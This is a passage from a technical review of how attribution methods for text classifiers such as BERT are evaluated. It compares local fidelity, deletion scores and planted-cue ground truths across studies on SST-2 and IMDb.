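SHAP does much better in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021), which uses models that add up several functions, each of which may depend on more than one feature. If one function depends jointly on "not" and "good", there is no single correct way to split its output between the two words. The matching procedure therefore groups such features and compares only the group's total in the model with its total in the explanation.

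They also added the average true contribution back to the SHAP values before comparing, because SHAP measures contributions relative to the average over background data. On seven models trained on three tabular datasets and MNIST's handwritten digits, SHAP's average cosine distance from the truth was at most 0.049, while LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues compared SHAP values with wᵢxᵢ without this correction, which may partly explain SHAP's poor scores in their study.

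Carmichael and Scheirer also checked whether the methods whose contributions summed most closely to the model's output were the ones closest to the true contributions. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.2 to 1.0 across the seven models, so the accuracy of the sum did not reliably predict explanation error. An accurate sum is a weak form of local fidelity because it shows agreement with the model only at the original input.

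Readable models avoid the "blame problem". *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) uses this term for cases where a bad score may be the fault of the model rather than the explanation. For example, some researchers generate data from a known formula, train a network on it and treat the formula as the truth. If the network learned something else, a correct explanation of the network gets a bad score. With logistic regression, the truth comes from the model itself, so a bad score reflects an error in the explanation.

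However, these models are unlike the ones people need to explain. A method that fails on logistic regression is suspect, but one that succeeds there may still fail on BERT. Carmichael and Scheirer found that errors grew with the number of features and interactions. Neither of these experiments used text.

### Planted cues in SST-2 and IMDb

Nobody can read BERT's weights in this way, but researchers can control some of what it learns. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted made-up tokens in SST-2, IMDb and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They used three kinds of cue:

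- a single token that determines the label
- a token that determines the label only if another special token is also present
- a pair of tokens whose order determines the label.

They copied ordinary texts, inserted a cue at random positions and set the label to match the cue, regardless of the text's content. This made each dataset 20% larger. For two-token cues, they also scattered single tokens through ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that neither token was informative on its own.

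Then they checked that the models had learned the cues. On test texts that all contained a cue, every model was at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data were 50% accurate. The cue was therefore enough to predict the label, and nothing else in the text could predict it.

For a cue of k tokens, precision here is the share of those tokens that an attribution ranks in its top k. The table shows results for BERT and for an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. Integrated gradients and LIME are each shown in one of their better configurations.

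| Model and method | SST-2, one token | SST-2, token in context | SST-2, ordered pair | IMDb, one token | IMDb, token in context | IMDb, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient (L2 norm) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT, gradient (mean) | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
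| BERT, LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| LSTM, gradient (L2 norm) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LSTM, gradient (mean) | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

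The L2 norm of the gradient was by far the best method for BERT, but for the LSTM it found only about half the tokens in two-token cues. Using the gradient's mean instead of its norm lowered precision on BERT from 0.99 to 0.41 for a single-token cue in SST-2. On the same cue, integrated gradients with the mask token as the baseline scored 0.71 when computed from logits and 0.48 when computed from probabilities.

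The L2 norm's success on BERT shows how much explanation error and local fidelity can disagree. A gradient norm doesn't predict any particular change in s, so there is no reason to expect it to have low infidelity. Yet it is very good at finding the words that decide the label. Someone looking for unwanted cues in a classifier only needs to find those words, and ranking methods by infidelity could lead them to reject the best one for the task.

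Precision covers only the top words, so Bastings and colleagues also report how many of the top-ranked words it takes to include the whole cue. For the LSTM on the Wikipedia comments, with the ordered pair as the cue, the norm and the mean of the gradient had similar precision, 0.56 and 0.60. But including the whole cue took an average of 13 words with the norm and 21 with the mean.

This design assumes that the planted tokens matter more to the model than any other word. That seems reasonable, and the results were similar when the cue contradicted the text's original label. But the ground truth is only a set of words, so it can't show whether a cue token's score should be 0.4 or 0.04, or whether the other words' scores are right. Each result also comes from a single trained model. Finally, a cue that determines the label by itself is easier to find than the scattered, repetitive praise in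 a real review.

### Texts stitched together from two classes

*TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) changed the texts to be explained, not the training data. It joined sentences from different classes in random order and used each method to explain one of those classes. It assumes that evidence for a class lies in that class's sentences and evidence against it in the others.

For each sentence, they add up the positive and the negative attributions separately and divide by the sentence's length. Let P be the size of the positive total and N the size of the negative total, with "in" for sentences of the class to be explained and "out" for the rest. The score is

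TextFocus = (P_in + N_out) / (P_in + N_out + P_out + N_in).

A score of 1 means all the attribution is on the correct side, and random attributions score about 0.5. The classifiers were versions of DistilBERT, a smaller model based on BERT.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDb | Tweets labelled by emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Four other gradient-based methods | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

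The plain gradient was among the methods at chance level. Mariotti and colleagues reduced it with the mean, which also did badly in the cue experiments, so this result doesn't contradict the L2 norm's success in those experiments. The order of integrated gradients and LIME reverses between SST-2 and IMDb, but the difference between them is small on both datasets.

Real reviews can violate the assumption. A positive review may complain about the ending, and an attribution that correctly marks the complaint as negative loses points. Mariotti and colleagues reduced the problem by using only texts that the classifier labelled correctly. To check whether stitching distorted the attributions, they also repeated one sentence several times within a text and found that the ranking of its words stayed much the same from copy to copy.

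TextFocus can't test which words within a sentence matter. Its score would stay the same if all the credit in "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well" moved from "amazingly" to "the", or if every attribution value were ten times as large.

### Labels that nothing predicts

The opposite approach is to use data in which no token predicts the label. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on strings of 20 tokens with random labels. In one dataset, every token was a full stop or a comma. The models predicted new labels no better than chance. Because no position carries information about the label, an attribution method should rank each of the 20 positions first equally often over many strings.

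They measured how far each method departed from this even spread, on a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1. For the full stops and commas, the plain gradient scored 0.53 on BERT and 0.66 on ModernBERT, integrated gradients scored 0.11 and 0.16, and LIME scored 0.23 and 0.07. The plain gradient strongly favoured the start of the string on ModernBERT, while attributions on BERT tended to favour the end. The plain gradient was the most uneven method in five of the six combinations of three datasets and two models.

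Deletion scores didn't detect this. On strings of different punctuation marks, sufficiency and comprehensiveness were between −0.07 and 0.01 for every method. These scores show only that the model's output hardly changed, whichever tokens were removed, although a sufficiency of 0 is normally very good and a comprehensiveness of 0 very bad.

But random labels don't guarantee that the model treats all positions alike. It may respond more strongly to the first token because of its pretraining or because it memorised some training strings. An attribution that ranked the first token highest would then describe the model correctly, so we again couldn't tell whether the method or the model was responsible for the ranking. Kamp and colleagues argue that the model can't be the only cause, because different methods gave different patterns for the same model.

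Looking only at the top-ranked token can also mislead. If a model gives nearly the same output for every string, the correct attribution is close to zero for every token. A method that assigns 0.0002 to one token and 0.0001 to the rest is almost perfectly right, but it still has a top-ranked token. Its infidelity would be close to zero, while the measure of unevenness could be high.

### The best attribution in a neighbourhood

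The attribution with the lowest infidelity in a stated neighbourhood can serve as a ground truth for any classifier and any text. Using it requires assuming only that the neighbourhood contains the changes that matter to the user. We can also use it to determine exactly when local fidelity and explanation error must agree.

As before, the vector I marks each removed word with a 1, and Δ is the actual fall in s. Define the matrix

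M = E[I Iᵀ].

Its entry for two words is the probability that both are removed, and its diagonal holds the probability that each single word is removed. The attribution that minimises infidelity is

φ* = M⁻¹ E[I Δ].

Yeh and colleagues proved an equivalent formula, and *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) gives it in this form. The formula requires M to be invertible. M is not invertible if two words are always removed together, because no test in that neighbourhood can show how to divide the credit between them.

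Now take any other attribution φ and write e = φ − φ* for its error. Its prediction misses the actual fall by

φ·I − Δ = e·I + (φ*·I − Δ).

Squaring this and taking the average gives three terms: the average of (e·I)², the infidelity of φ*, and a cross term. The cross term is 2eᵀ(Mφ* − E[I Δ]), which is zero by the definition of φ*. What remains is

INFD(φ) = INFD(φ*) + eᵀMe.

The first part is the same for every method. It is error that no attribution can remove, because one number per word can't represent interactions. The second part is a squared distance from φ*, in which M determines how much each kind of error counts.

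The review "not good" from the previous section can serve as a check. When the three possible removals are equally likely, φ* is 0.567 for "not" and 0.067 for "good".

| Attribution | Error for "not" | Error for "good" | Floor | eᵀMe | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | −0.117 | −0.117 | 0.054 | 0.027 | 0.082 |
| Occlusion | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.054 | 0.109 | 0.163 |

Local fidelity and explanation error therefore rank attributions identically if the ground truth is φ* for the same neighbourhood and the distance is the one that M defines. If either condition fails, the rankings may differ. Planted cues and stitched texts meet neither condition.

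The simplest case is to remove one word at a time, with all d words equally likely. M is then the identity matrix divided by d, so the distance is the ordinary L2 norm apart from a constant factor, and φ* is occlusion. A researcher who uses occlusion as the ground truth and measures L2 distance is therefore ranking methods by infidelity on single-word removals.

Infidelity averages squared distances over texts, so it can rank two methods differently than the average distance does. Suppose one method is off by 0.1 on one text and 0.5 on another of the same length, while a second method is off by 0.35 on both. The first method has the lower average distance (0.30 against 0.35) but the higher average squared distance (0.13 against 0.1225).

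### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Even with an agreed ground truth, the choice of distance can reverse a ranking. Suppose a hypothetical classifier is linear in the presence of the words in the review "Sharp, moving, rather slow", so that φ* is the same in every neighbourhood. The values of φ* for the four words, in order, are 0.20, 0.42, 0.05 and −0.05. Attribution A is wrong about only one word, with errors of (0.3, 0, 0, 0), while attribution B is slightly wrong about all four, with errors of (0.12, 0.12, 0.12, 0.12). A is closer to φ* by L1 distance (0.30 versus 0.48), but B is closer by Euclidean distance (0.24 versus 0.30).

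The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute errors, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the L∞ norm is the largest absolute error. The table also includes an attribution equal to ten times φ*. Because the classifier is linear, the minimum infidelity is zero and each attribution's infidelity equals eᵀMe.

| Measure | A: 0.50, 0.42, 0.05, −0.05 | B: 0.32, 0.54, 0.17, 0.07 | 10φ* | Better of A and B |
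|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 error | 0.30 | 0.48 | 6.48 | A |
| L2 error | 0.30 | 0.24 | 4.23 | B |
| L∞ error | 0.30 | 0.12 | 3.78 | B |
| Infidelity, one word removed | 0.0225 | 0.0144 | 4.48 | B |
| Infidelity, each word removed with probability ½ | 0.045 | 0.072 | 12.3 | A |
| Cosine similarity | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1 | B |
| Spearman correlation | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | B |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 1 | 1 | B |

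The two infidelity rows disagree because of M. If each word is removed independently with probability one half, the diagonal of M is ½ and every other entry is ¼. In matrix form,

M = (I + 11ᵀ)/4,

where I now stands for the identity matrix and 1 for a vector of ones. The distance becomes

eᵀMe = (Σeᵢ² + (Σeᵢ)²)/4.

Errors with the same sign add up in the second sum. Infidelity is (0.09 + 0.09)/4 = 0.045 for A and (0.0576 + 0.2304)/4 = 0.072 for B. If B's errors alternated in sign, they would cancel in the second sum, and its infidelity would be 0.0144.

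The deletion rate determines how much this matters. At a rate of p, the weight is p(1 − p) on Σeᵢ² and p² on (Σeᵢ)². B has the lower infidelity when p is below about 19%, and A does above that. Here φ* is the same at every rate, so only the distance changes.

In general, if all d words have the same error c, then at a deletion rate of one half

eᵀMe = dc²(d + 1)/4.

If the errors have the same size but alternate in sign and sum to zero, the result is dc²/4. The result for the constant error is therefore d + 1 times as large, even though both sets of errors have the same L2 norm. This factor is 21 for a 20-word sentence, about the length of those in SST-2, and 229 for a 228-word review, about the average length in IMDb.

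If every word's score in the long review is 0.005 too high, the L2 error is only 0.075, but infidelity rises by 0.33. Getting one word's score wrong by 0.3 raises infidelity by only 0.045, even though that error could easily change which word ranks first. On long reviews, a ranking by infidelity can therefore depend mostly on whether a method tends to score every word slightly too high or too low.

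The right distance depends on the use. L∞ suits cases where a large error on any single word would be a serious problem, such as checking whether a classifier relies on a person's name. L1 measures the total error in the credit assigned to words. The distance from M suits cases where people will add up attribution scores to predict the effect of removing several words.

### Cosine similarity, rank correlation and top-k overlap

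The last three measures in the table give 10φ* a perfect score. Cosine similarity depends only on the proportions between the numbers, rank correlation only on their order, and top-k overlap only on which words are in the top k. These measures are useful for comparing methods whose numbers are in different units, but they can't support any claim about how much s will fall.

Rank correlation can also miss a wrong sign. Attribution B has a perfect rank correlation even though it counts "slow" as praise. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues computed Spearman correlation on absolute values because tools often order features that way. Reversing the sign of every attribution value therefore wouldn't change their scores.

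They prefer rank correlation because users typically see a short list of ranked features, but they note that it can work poorly when many features are unimportant, since the order of those features is then mostly noise. The problem is severe in long reviews. Suppose an attribution correctly ranks the ten most important words of a 227-word review and puts the other 217, which barely matter, in random order. Its expected Spearman correlation with the true ranking is 0.13. For a 19-word sentence with three important words, the figure is 0.40. Top-k overlap avoids this problem by ignoring the unimportant words, provided k isn't too large.

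Top-k overlap is a weak measure when the reference is poorly chosen. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* compares an explanation's top k features with those that have the largest weights in a logistic regression, which are the same for every input. In a text classifier, a heavily weighted word like "terrible" would be on the reference list even for reviews that don't contain it. Using the terms wᵢxᵢ as the reference avoids this because they are zero for absent words.

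Akhavan Rahnama suggests cosine similarity for text and images and rank correlation for tabular data, but regards the choice as unsettled. A small example in the paper is meant to show the measures favouring different attributions, but Akhavan Rahnama misreads two Euclidean distances as similarities, and all three measures actually favour the same attribution. The measures did disagree in Carmichael and Scheirer's tests on about 2,000 artificial models, where LIME and MAPLE, another method based on local linear fits, swapped ranks between cosine and Euclidean distance. LIME could explain only 39% of those models, so its comparison with MAPLE isn't entirely fair.

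### A logistic regression whose true weights came second

In *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff*, Naylor, French and colleagues (2021) found that the true explanation of a logistic regression did not have the best infidelity score, which it should have if infidelity measured distance from the truth. They trained classifiers to predict from hospital admission notes whether a patient would die in hospital, and computed infidelity on 100 notes. One classifier was an explainable boosting machine, which is readable like a logistic regression because it adds up a separate curve for each feature.

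| Explanation | Infidelity, logistic regression | Infidelity, boosting machine |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.001838 | 0.003325 |
| True explanation | 0.001918 | 0.003591 |
| LIME | 0.001947 | 0.003482 |

The ground truth's infidelity score fell between those of SHAP and LIME for logistic regression, but was the worst for the boosting machine. Naylor and colleagues call the result surprising and suggest looking for better ways to apply infidelity to text. Some possible causes follow from the derivation above.

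The classifiers took TF-IDF vectors as input, with one entry for each word in the vocabulary. An entry is high if the word is frequent in this note and rare in others, and zero if the word is absent. Naylor and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the vectors instead of removing words, so I is now the noise. If every entry gets independent noise with variance σ², M is σ² times the identity matrix, and infidelity is a floor plus σ² times the squared L2 error.

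A logistic regression's log-odds are exactly linear in the vector. On that scale, φ* is the weight vector w, and its infidelity is zero, which is also the floor. The reported value is 0.0019, so the test must have used either a different scale or a "true explanation" other than the weights.

Both are plausible. The true local explanation may have consisted of the contributions wᵢxᵢ. These predict what happens if a word's entry drops to zero, but not the effect of a little noise, which depends on the slope wᵢ. Yeh and colleagues call such products global attributions, whereas this test suits local ones. The boosting machine supports this possibility because it has curves instead of weights, so its true explanation almost certainly consists of contributions.

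The scale also matters. If s was a probability p, the best attribution is approximately w times p(1 − p), a factor of at most 0.25. SHAP values computed from probabilities would then be on the right scale, but contributions in log-odds would not.

A hypothetical example shows that the two mismatches together can rank SHAP ahead of the truth. Three words have weights of 2, −1 and 1.5, TF-IDF values of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, and average values of 0.1 each. The probability p is about 0.11, so p(1 − p) is about 0.1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The best attribution is then about (0.20, −0.10, 0.15).

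| Attribution | Values | σ² × squared L2 error |
|---|---|---|
| True weights, in log-odds | 2, −1, 1.5 | 0.0587 |
| True contributions, in log-odds | 0.60, −0.20, 0 | 0.0019 |
| SHAP, in probability (approximate) | 0.04, −0.01, −0.015 | 0.0006 |
| Blank | 0, 0, 0 | 0.0007 |

The true contributions do worse than a blank attribution, and SHAP does only slightly better than one. SHAP's advantage here comes mostly from its values being small.

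Naylor and colleagues' real scores are much closer together. For logistic regression, the best and worst differ by less than 6%. One possible reason is that the noise affected every word in the vocabulary, including the thousands that a given note doesn't contain. If all three explanations give those words little or no weight, they all fail to predict most of the change in the output, and infidelity mainly measures the size of that change. Scoring a blank attribution would test this. With only 100 notes, such small differences could also be due to chance.

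Top-k overlap separates SHAP from LIME much more clearly. In the one note that Naylor and colleagues show for the logistic regression, all but one of SHAP's top features matched the true ones, while only two of LIME's did. Yet LIME's infidelity was just 1.5% higher than that of the true explanation.

Removing words and measuring log-odds should make the anomaly disappear. Removing a word sets its entry to zero and lowers the log-odds by exactly wᵢxᵢ, as long as the software doesn't rescale the rest of the vector. The true contributions would then be φ*, which would have an infidelity of zero, the best possible score.

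## What experiments on sentiment data found

Three studies computed both local fidelity and deletion scores for the same explanations of film reviews. In two of them, the method that best predicted the classifier's output had no clear lead on some reviews when each method was tested by removing the words it ranked highest. Other studies compared only different deletion scores, which also gave conflicting results about which methods work.

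### SLALOM on IMDb

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, tested an explanation method called SLALOM on IMDb reviews. SLALOM gives each token two numbers, a value v and a weight w, and predicts the log-odds of "positive" as a weighted average:

log-odds = Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

A token's value is the predicted log-odds of a text that contains only that token. Its weight determines how much it counts alongside other tokens. In one review, "the" had a positive value but a very low weight, so it hardly affected the prediction for the whole review.

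SLALOM has two versions. SLALOM-fidel fits its numbers using copies of the review with up to five tokens deleted, while the faster SLALOM-eff uses random pairs of the review's tokens. The classifiers were two-layer versions of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. After training on 5,000 reviews, they correctly labelled 90%, 88% and 74% of 100 test reviews, respectively.

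Leemann and colleagues measured local fidelity by deleting up to ten random tokens and comparing the predicted change in output with the actual change. This is the infidelity metric applied to small deletions. SLALOM-fidel's mean squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the second-best method, layer-wise relevance propagation. The other surrogate methods had errors close to that of layer-wise relevance propagation.

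They also computed AOPC on IMDb in two directions. Deletion removes the highest-ranked tokens first, and a higher score is better. Insertion starts from an empty text, adds the highest-ranked tokens first and averages how far s remains below its original value, so a lower score is better. Both require a single number per token, so for SLALOM they used the product wv in the table.

| Method | Deletion, BERT | Deletion, DistilBERT | Deletion, GPT-2 | Insertion, BERT | Insertion, DistilBERT | Insertion, GPT-2 |
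|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLALOM-fidel | 0.901 | 0.854 | 0.844 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.050 |
| SLALOM-eff | 0.885 | 0.886 | 0.784 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 0.089 |
| SHAP | 0.881 | 0.864 | 0.859 | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.852 | 0.865 | 0.833 | 0.030 | 0.023 | 0.069 |
| LIME | 0.875 | 0.838 | 0.479 | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.230 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.084 | 0.143 | 0.289 | 0.557 | 0.495 | 0.454 |
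| Gradient | 0.069 | 0.131 | 0.269 | 0.611 | 0.508 | 0.493 |

The caption above the paper's insertion results mislabels them as deletion results. The text describes them as insertion results, and the numbers fit only that description, because SHAP and SLALOM would be among the worst methods if these were deletion results.

SLALOM-fidel loses its large lead here. Averaged over the three classifiers, it scores 0.866 on deletion against SHAP's 0.868, and both score 0.032 on insertion. On Yelp restaurant reviews, it scores much worse than SHAP on deletion, 0.687 against 0.854.

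One reason for the tie on IMDb is that the scores can differ only slightly. With BERT, the five best methods score between 0.852 and 0.901 on deletion, with standard errors of 0.010 to 0.019. A score that high means s collapses almost as soon as the first tokens are removed, and several different token rankings can produce this collapse.

Another possible reason is that ranking tokens by the product wv leaves out F, the prediction for the whole review. According to the paper's derivation, slightly reducing a token's presence changes the log-odds in proportion to w(v − F). If a text has two tokens, one with v = 4 and w = 1 and the other with v = 3 and w = 2, then F is 3.33. The products are 4 and 6, so the second token ranks first. But deleting that token raises the log-odds to 4, while deleting the first lowers them to 3. SLALOM predicts both changes correctly from v and w, and the error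 arises only from multiplying them into a single score.

### Rank correlations from the same tables

The paper shows removal errors only as curves, so readers can't calculate a full rank correlation between them and AOPC. Its tables do allow two related comparisons, one between deletion and insertion and the other between deletion and agreement with naive Bayes. Naive Bayes is a simple classifier whose word weights come from counting how often each word occurs in positive and negative reviews. Leemann and colleagues used those weights as a stand-in for the ground truth. The table gives Spearman correlations between the resulting rankings of methods.

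| Classifier | Deletion and insertion, all seven methods | Deletion and insertion, without the two gradient methods | Deletion and naive Bayes, without the two gradient methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.70 |
| DistilBERT | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

For BERT and DistilBERT, deletion and insertion agree mostly because of the two methods that clearly fail. The differences among the other five are often smaller than the standard errors, so these correlations could easily change with another sample of reviews. The methods differ more clearly on GPT-2, where deletion and insertion rank them in the same order.

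The correlation for BERT is negative because SLALOM-fidel ranks first of the five methods on deletion but last on agreement with naive Bayes, while relevance propagation ranks last on deletion and first on agreement. SLALOM-fidel's low agreement doesn't count against it. This is another instance of the blame problem, since naive Bayes weights describe the training data and BERT may have learned something else from that data.

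The failure of integrated gradients is surprising because it did about as well as LIME on IMDb in the stitched-review tests by Mariotti and colleagues. Its scores here may therefore reflect how the researchers computed it or reduced it to one number per token.

The order also depends on the type of classifier. Leemann and colleagues converted IMDb reviews to TF-IDF vectors, which ignore word order, and trained a small network on them. SHAP had the best average for the three transformers, but it scored 0.802 on deletion for this network, behind LIME at 0.948 and SLALOM-eff at 0.960.

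### Why a transformer can't be additive

BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 are transformers, networks that use attention to draw on other tokens' representations when computing each token's own. Leemann and colleagues prove that a transformer can't represent an additive model, which sums a fixed contribution from each word. The only exceptions are models whose output is constant or depends only on the first token.

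The proof uses texts that repeat a single word, such as "perfect" and "perfect perfect". Attention takes a weighted average of one vector per token, with weights that sum to 1. If all the tokens are the same, their vectors are too, and the average does not depend on how many there are. The rest of the network therefore receives the same input and gives the same output for every length. The same holds for further layers, since each layer passes on identical vectors. But an additive model that gives "perfect" a contribution of 1.5 must output 1.5 more for every repetition.

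This proof assumes that the transformer has no positional embeddings, which are vectors that encode each token's position. Real transformers of this kind have them, so the second "perfect" does differ from the first. Leemann and colleagues argue that this makes little difference in practice, because the network would have to undo the averaging for every possible text, and a network of realistic size couldn't do that. They don't prove this, but they support it with experiments on unmodified models.

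In one experiment, transformers were trained on texts generated from ten words, with labels that followed an additive rule. Simple fully connected networks learned the rule fairly well, but the transformers gave almost the same output however often "perfect" occurred. The next table shows the rounded log-odds from a four-layer BERT. The additive model can give a word a different contribution in each position, and its contributions are calculated from the table's first four rows.

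| Text | BERT | Additive model | SLALOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| worst | −2.6 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.6 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 | −2.6 | −0.05 |

The additive model can match the first two rows only if a second "perfect" contributes nothing, so it can't predict that "perfect" cancels "worst". SLALOM predicts this because it takes an average. Its advantage varied between networks. For a two-layer BERT on the ten-word texts, SLALOM's mean squared error was 0.10 and a linear model's was 0.28. For a two-layer GPT-2, the errors were 0.22 and 0.25.

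The theorem has weaker implications for attributions than the paper suggests. It rules out a transformer that is additive on all texts, but an attribution only has to predict how the output changes when words are removed from one text. The proof also compares texts of different lengths, whereas replacing the removed words with mask tokens keeps the length fixed. A transformer that attends equally to every token then averages a fixed number of vectors, so its output can be exactly additive.

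Even with real deletion, the error can be small. Suppose a classifier gives all n tokens equal weight, so that its log-odds are the plain average of their values. Deleting k tokens then lowers the log-odds by

Σ(vᵢ − F)/(n − k),

where the sum runs over the deleted tokens. An attribution that is exact for single deletions has n − 1 in the denominator instead. For ten deletions from a 200-token review, its prediction is only about 5% too small. For ten deletions from a 20-token sentence, it is almost 50% too small. The gap is wider when a few tokens receive most of the attention.

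The failure of additivity may not explain the whole 70% reduction in error, because SLALOM-fidel is also fitted to copies of the review with up to five tokens deleted, which closely resemble the test texts. LIME's usual samples range from nearly complete reviews to nearly empty ones. Fitting a linear surrogate to SLALOM-fidel's samples would show how much of the reduction comes from the choice of samples.

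### R² by length of review

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX, their surrogate with extra terms for groups of words, on 160 reviews, 152 from IMDb and eight from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They sorted the reviews by length into eight groups of 20. To measure R², they replaced random words with the unknown-word token. Every combination of words was equally likely, so a typical test text was missing about half its words.

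The experiments compared SPEX with LIME, SHAP and the Banzhaf value. A word's Banzhaf value is the average fall in s when that word is removed, with all combinations of the other words weighted equally.

| Words in review | SPEX | LIME | Banzhaf | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.68 | −0.25 |
| 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
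| 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| 512–1,013 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.61 | −4.78 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 | −17.31 |

The scores in the Banzhaf column are close to the best any attribution can achieve on this test. When every combination of words is equally likely, the exact Banzhaf values are the coefficients of the best linear fit. For reviews of 256 to 511 words, any method that gives one number per word therefore leaves at least about 38% of the variation in the output unexplained. LIME already reaches this limit.

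SPEX overcomes this limitation by including a small number of interactions between words. For reviews of 128 to 255 words, its surrogate averaged 114 terms, fewer than one per word.

SHAP's R² is negative for every group from 32 words up. Kang and colleagues point out that Shapley values are designed to add up to the output for the full text, which doesn't make them good at predicting the output for other texts. Suppose the logit is 4 for the full review and 0 for an empty one. With half the words missing on average, SHAP's predictions average 2, halfway between. If the classifier's actual outputs average 3 because the remaining praise is enough to keep the logit high, SHAP is off by 1 on average. If the variance of those outputs is 0.25, R² can't be higher than 1 − 1/0.25 = −3.

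This error probably matters more in long reviews, because R² divides the squared error by the variance of the outputs. Random halves of a long review tend to contain a similar mix of words, so their outputs vary little compared with the difference between the outputs for the full and the empty text.

An error of this kind needn't affect the order of the words, and a deletion score uses only that order. LIME had a higher R² than SHAP in all eight length groups, but on IMDb, SHAP had the better deletion score for all three transformers that Leemann and colleagues tested. The two types of metric therefore appear to rank LIME and SHAP in opposite orders, though the evidence is indirect because the studies used different classifiers and different ways of removing words. SHAP's lead over LIME on BERT was also only 0.006.

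### Removing the top words from the same reviews

Kang and colleagues also measured how much the output changed when they masked the set of r words that each surrogate identified as most influential. On long reviews, SPEX beat all the methods that give one number per word. On reviews of 32 to 63 words, it only matched the surrogates that include every pair of words, although its R² was slightly higher (0.93, against 0.90 for the best of them).

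SPEX can lead on R² but only tie on the removal test because the two tests alter the text differently. R² is calculated on texts with about half the words missing, while the removal test masks only a few. In a 32-word review, about six random combinations in 100,000 leave out five words or fewer. A test set of 10,000 will usually contain one such text or none, so R² reflects very little of how SPEX performs on the changes made in the removal test. Kang and colleagues also note that SPEX learns the output for all combinations of words and doesn't aim to find a few influential ones. The removal score depends only on which words are chosen, not on how accurate the predictions are.

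Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found in *ProxySPEX* that the two scores agreed better on long reviews. They observed that large interactions between several words usually come with interactions between fewer of the same words, a pattern that decision trees learn well. ProxySPEX therefore trains a series of small trees to imitate the classifier on masked texts, then extracts the most important interactions from them. It needs about a tenth as many runs of the classifier as SPEX.

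The sentiment data consisted of IMDb reviews with 256 to 512 words, and the classifier was a DistilBERT model. The method that assigns one number per word was the lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. For each review, every method received the same number of masked texts, from about 4,000 for the shortest reviews to about 37,000 for the longest. ProxySPEX had a higher R² than the lasso and kept improving with more texts, while the lasso levelled off. Removing the words ProxySPEX found also changed the output more. SPEX beat the lasso on removal too, but its R² was competitive only with the larger numbers of texts.

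On these long reviews, a surrogate with interactions does better on both metrics than explanations without them. This doesn't show that the two metrics would rank LIME, SHAP, occlusion and integrated gradients in the same order, because all four give one number per word, without interactions.

None of these three studies reports a rank correlation between local fidelity and deletion scores. Leemann and colleagues published numbers for the deletion scores and curves for the prediction errors, Kang and colleagues did the opposite, and Butler and colleagues showed both as curves. The closest evidence is from *DocXEval*, where infidelity didn't correlate with any faithfulness score, but that benchmark uses document pages instead of reviews.

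### How often a score prefers an attribution to random numbers

Chan and colleagues compared six scores by their diagnosticity, which is how often a score ranks an attribution presumed faithful above a random one. For each dataset and classifier, they drew a text and one of six attribution methods 8,000 times. Each time, they also gave each word in the text a random number between 0 and 1, then checked which of the two attributions each score ranked higher. The six methods were LIME, occlusion, and two versions each of the gradient and integrated gradients, one using the mean and the other the L2 norm to get a single number per word.

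The experiments tested three metrics besides comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the flip score. The top-word flip checks whether removing the highest-ranked word changes the class. Single-word correlation compares each word's attribution with the effect of removing that word. Monotonicity correlates the attributions with s as more of the top-ranked words are removed. The classifiers were BERT and a convolutional neural network (CNN), a simpler model that processes a few neighbouring words at a time.

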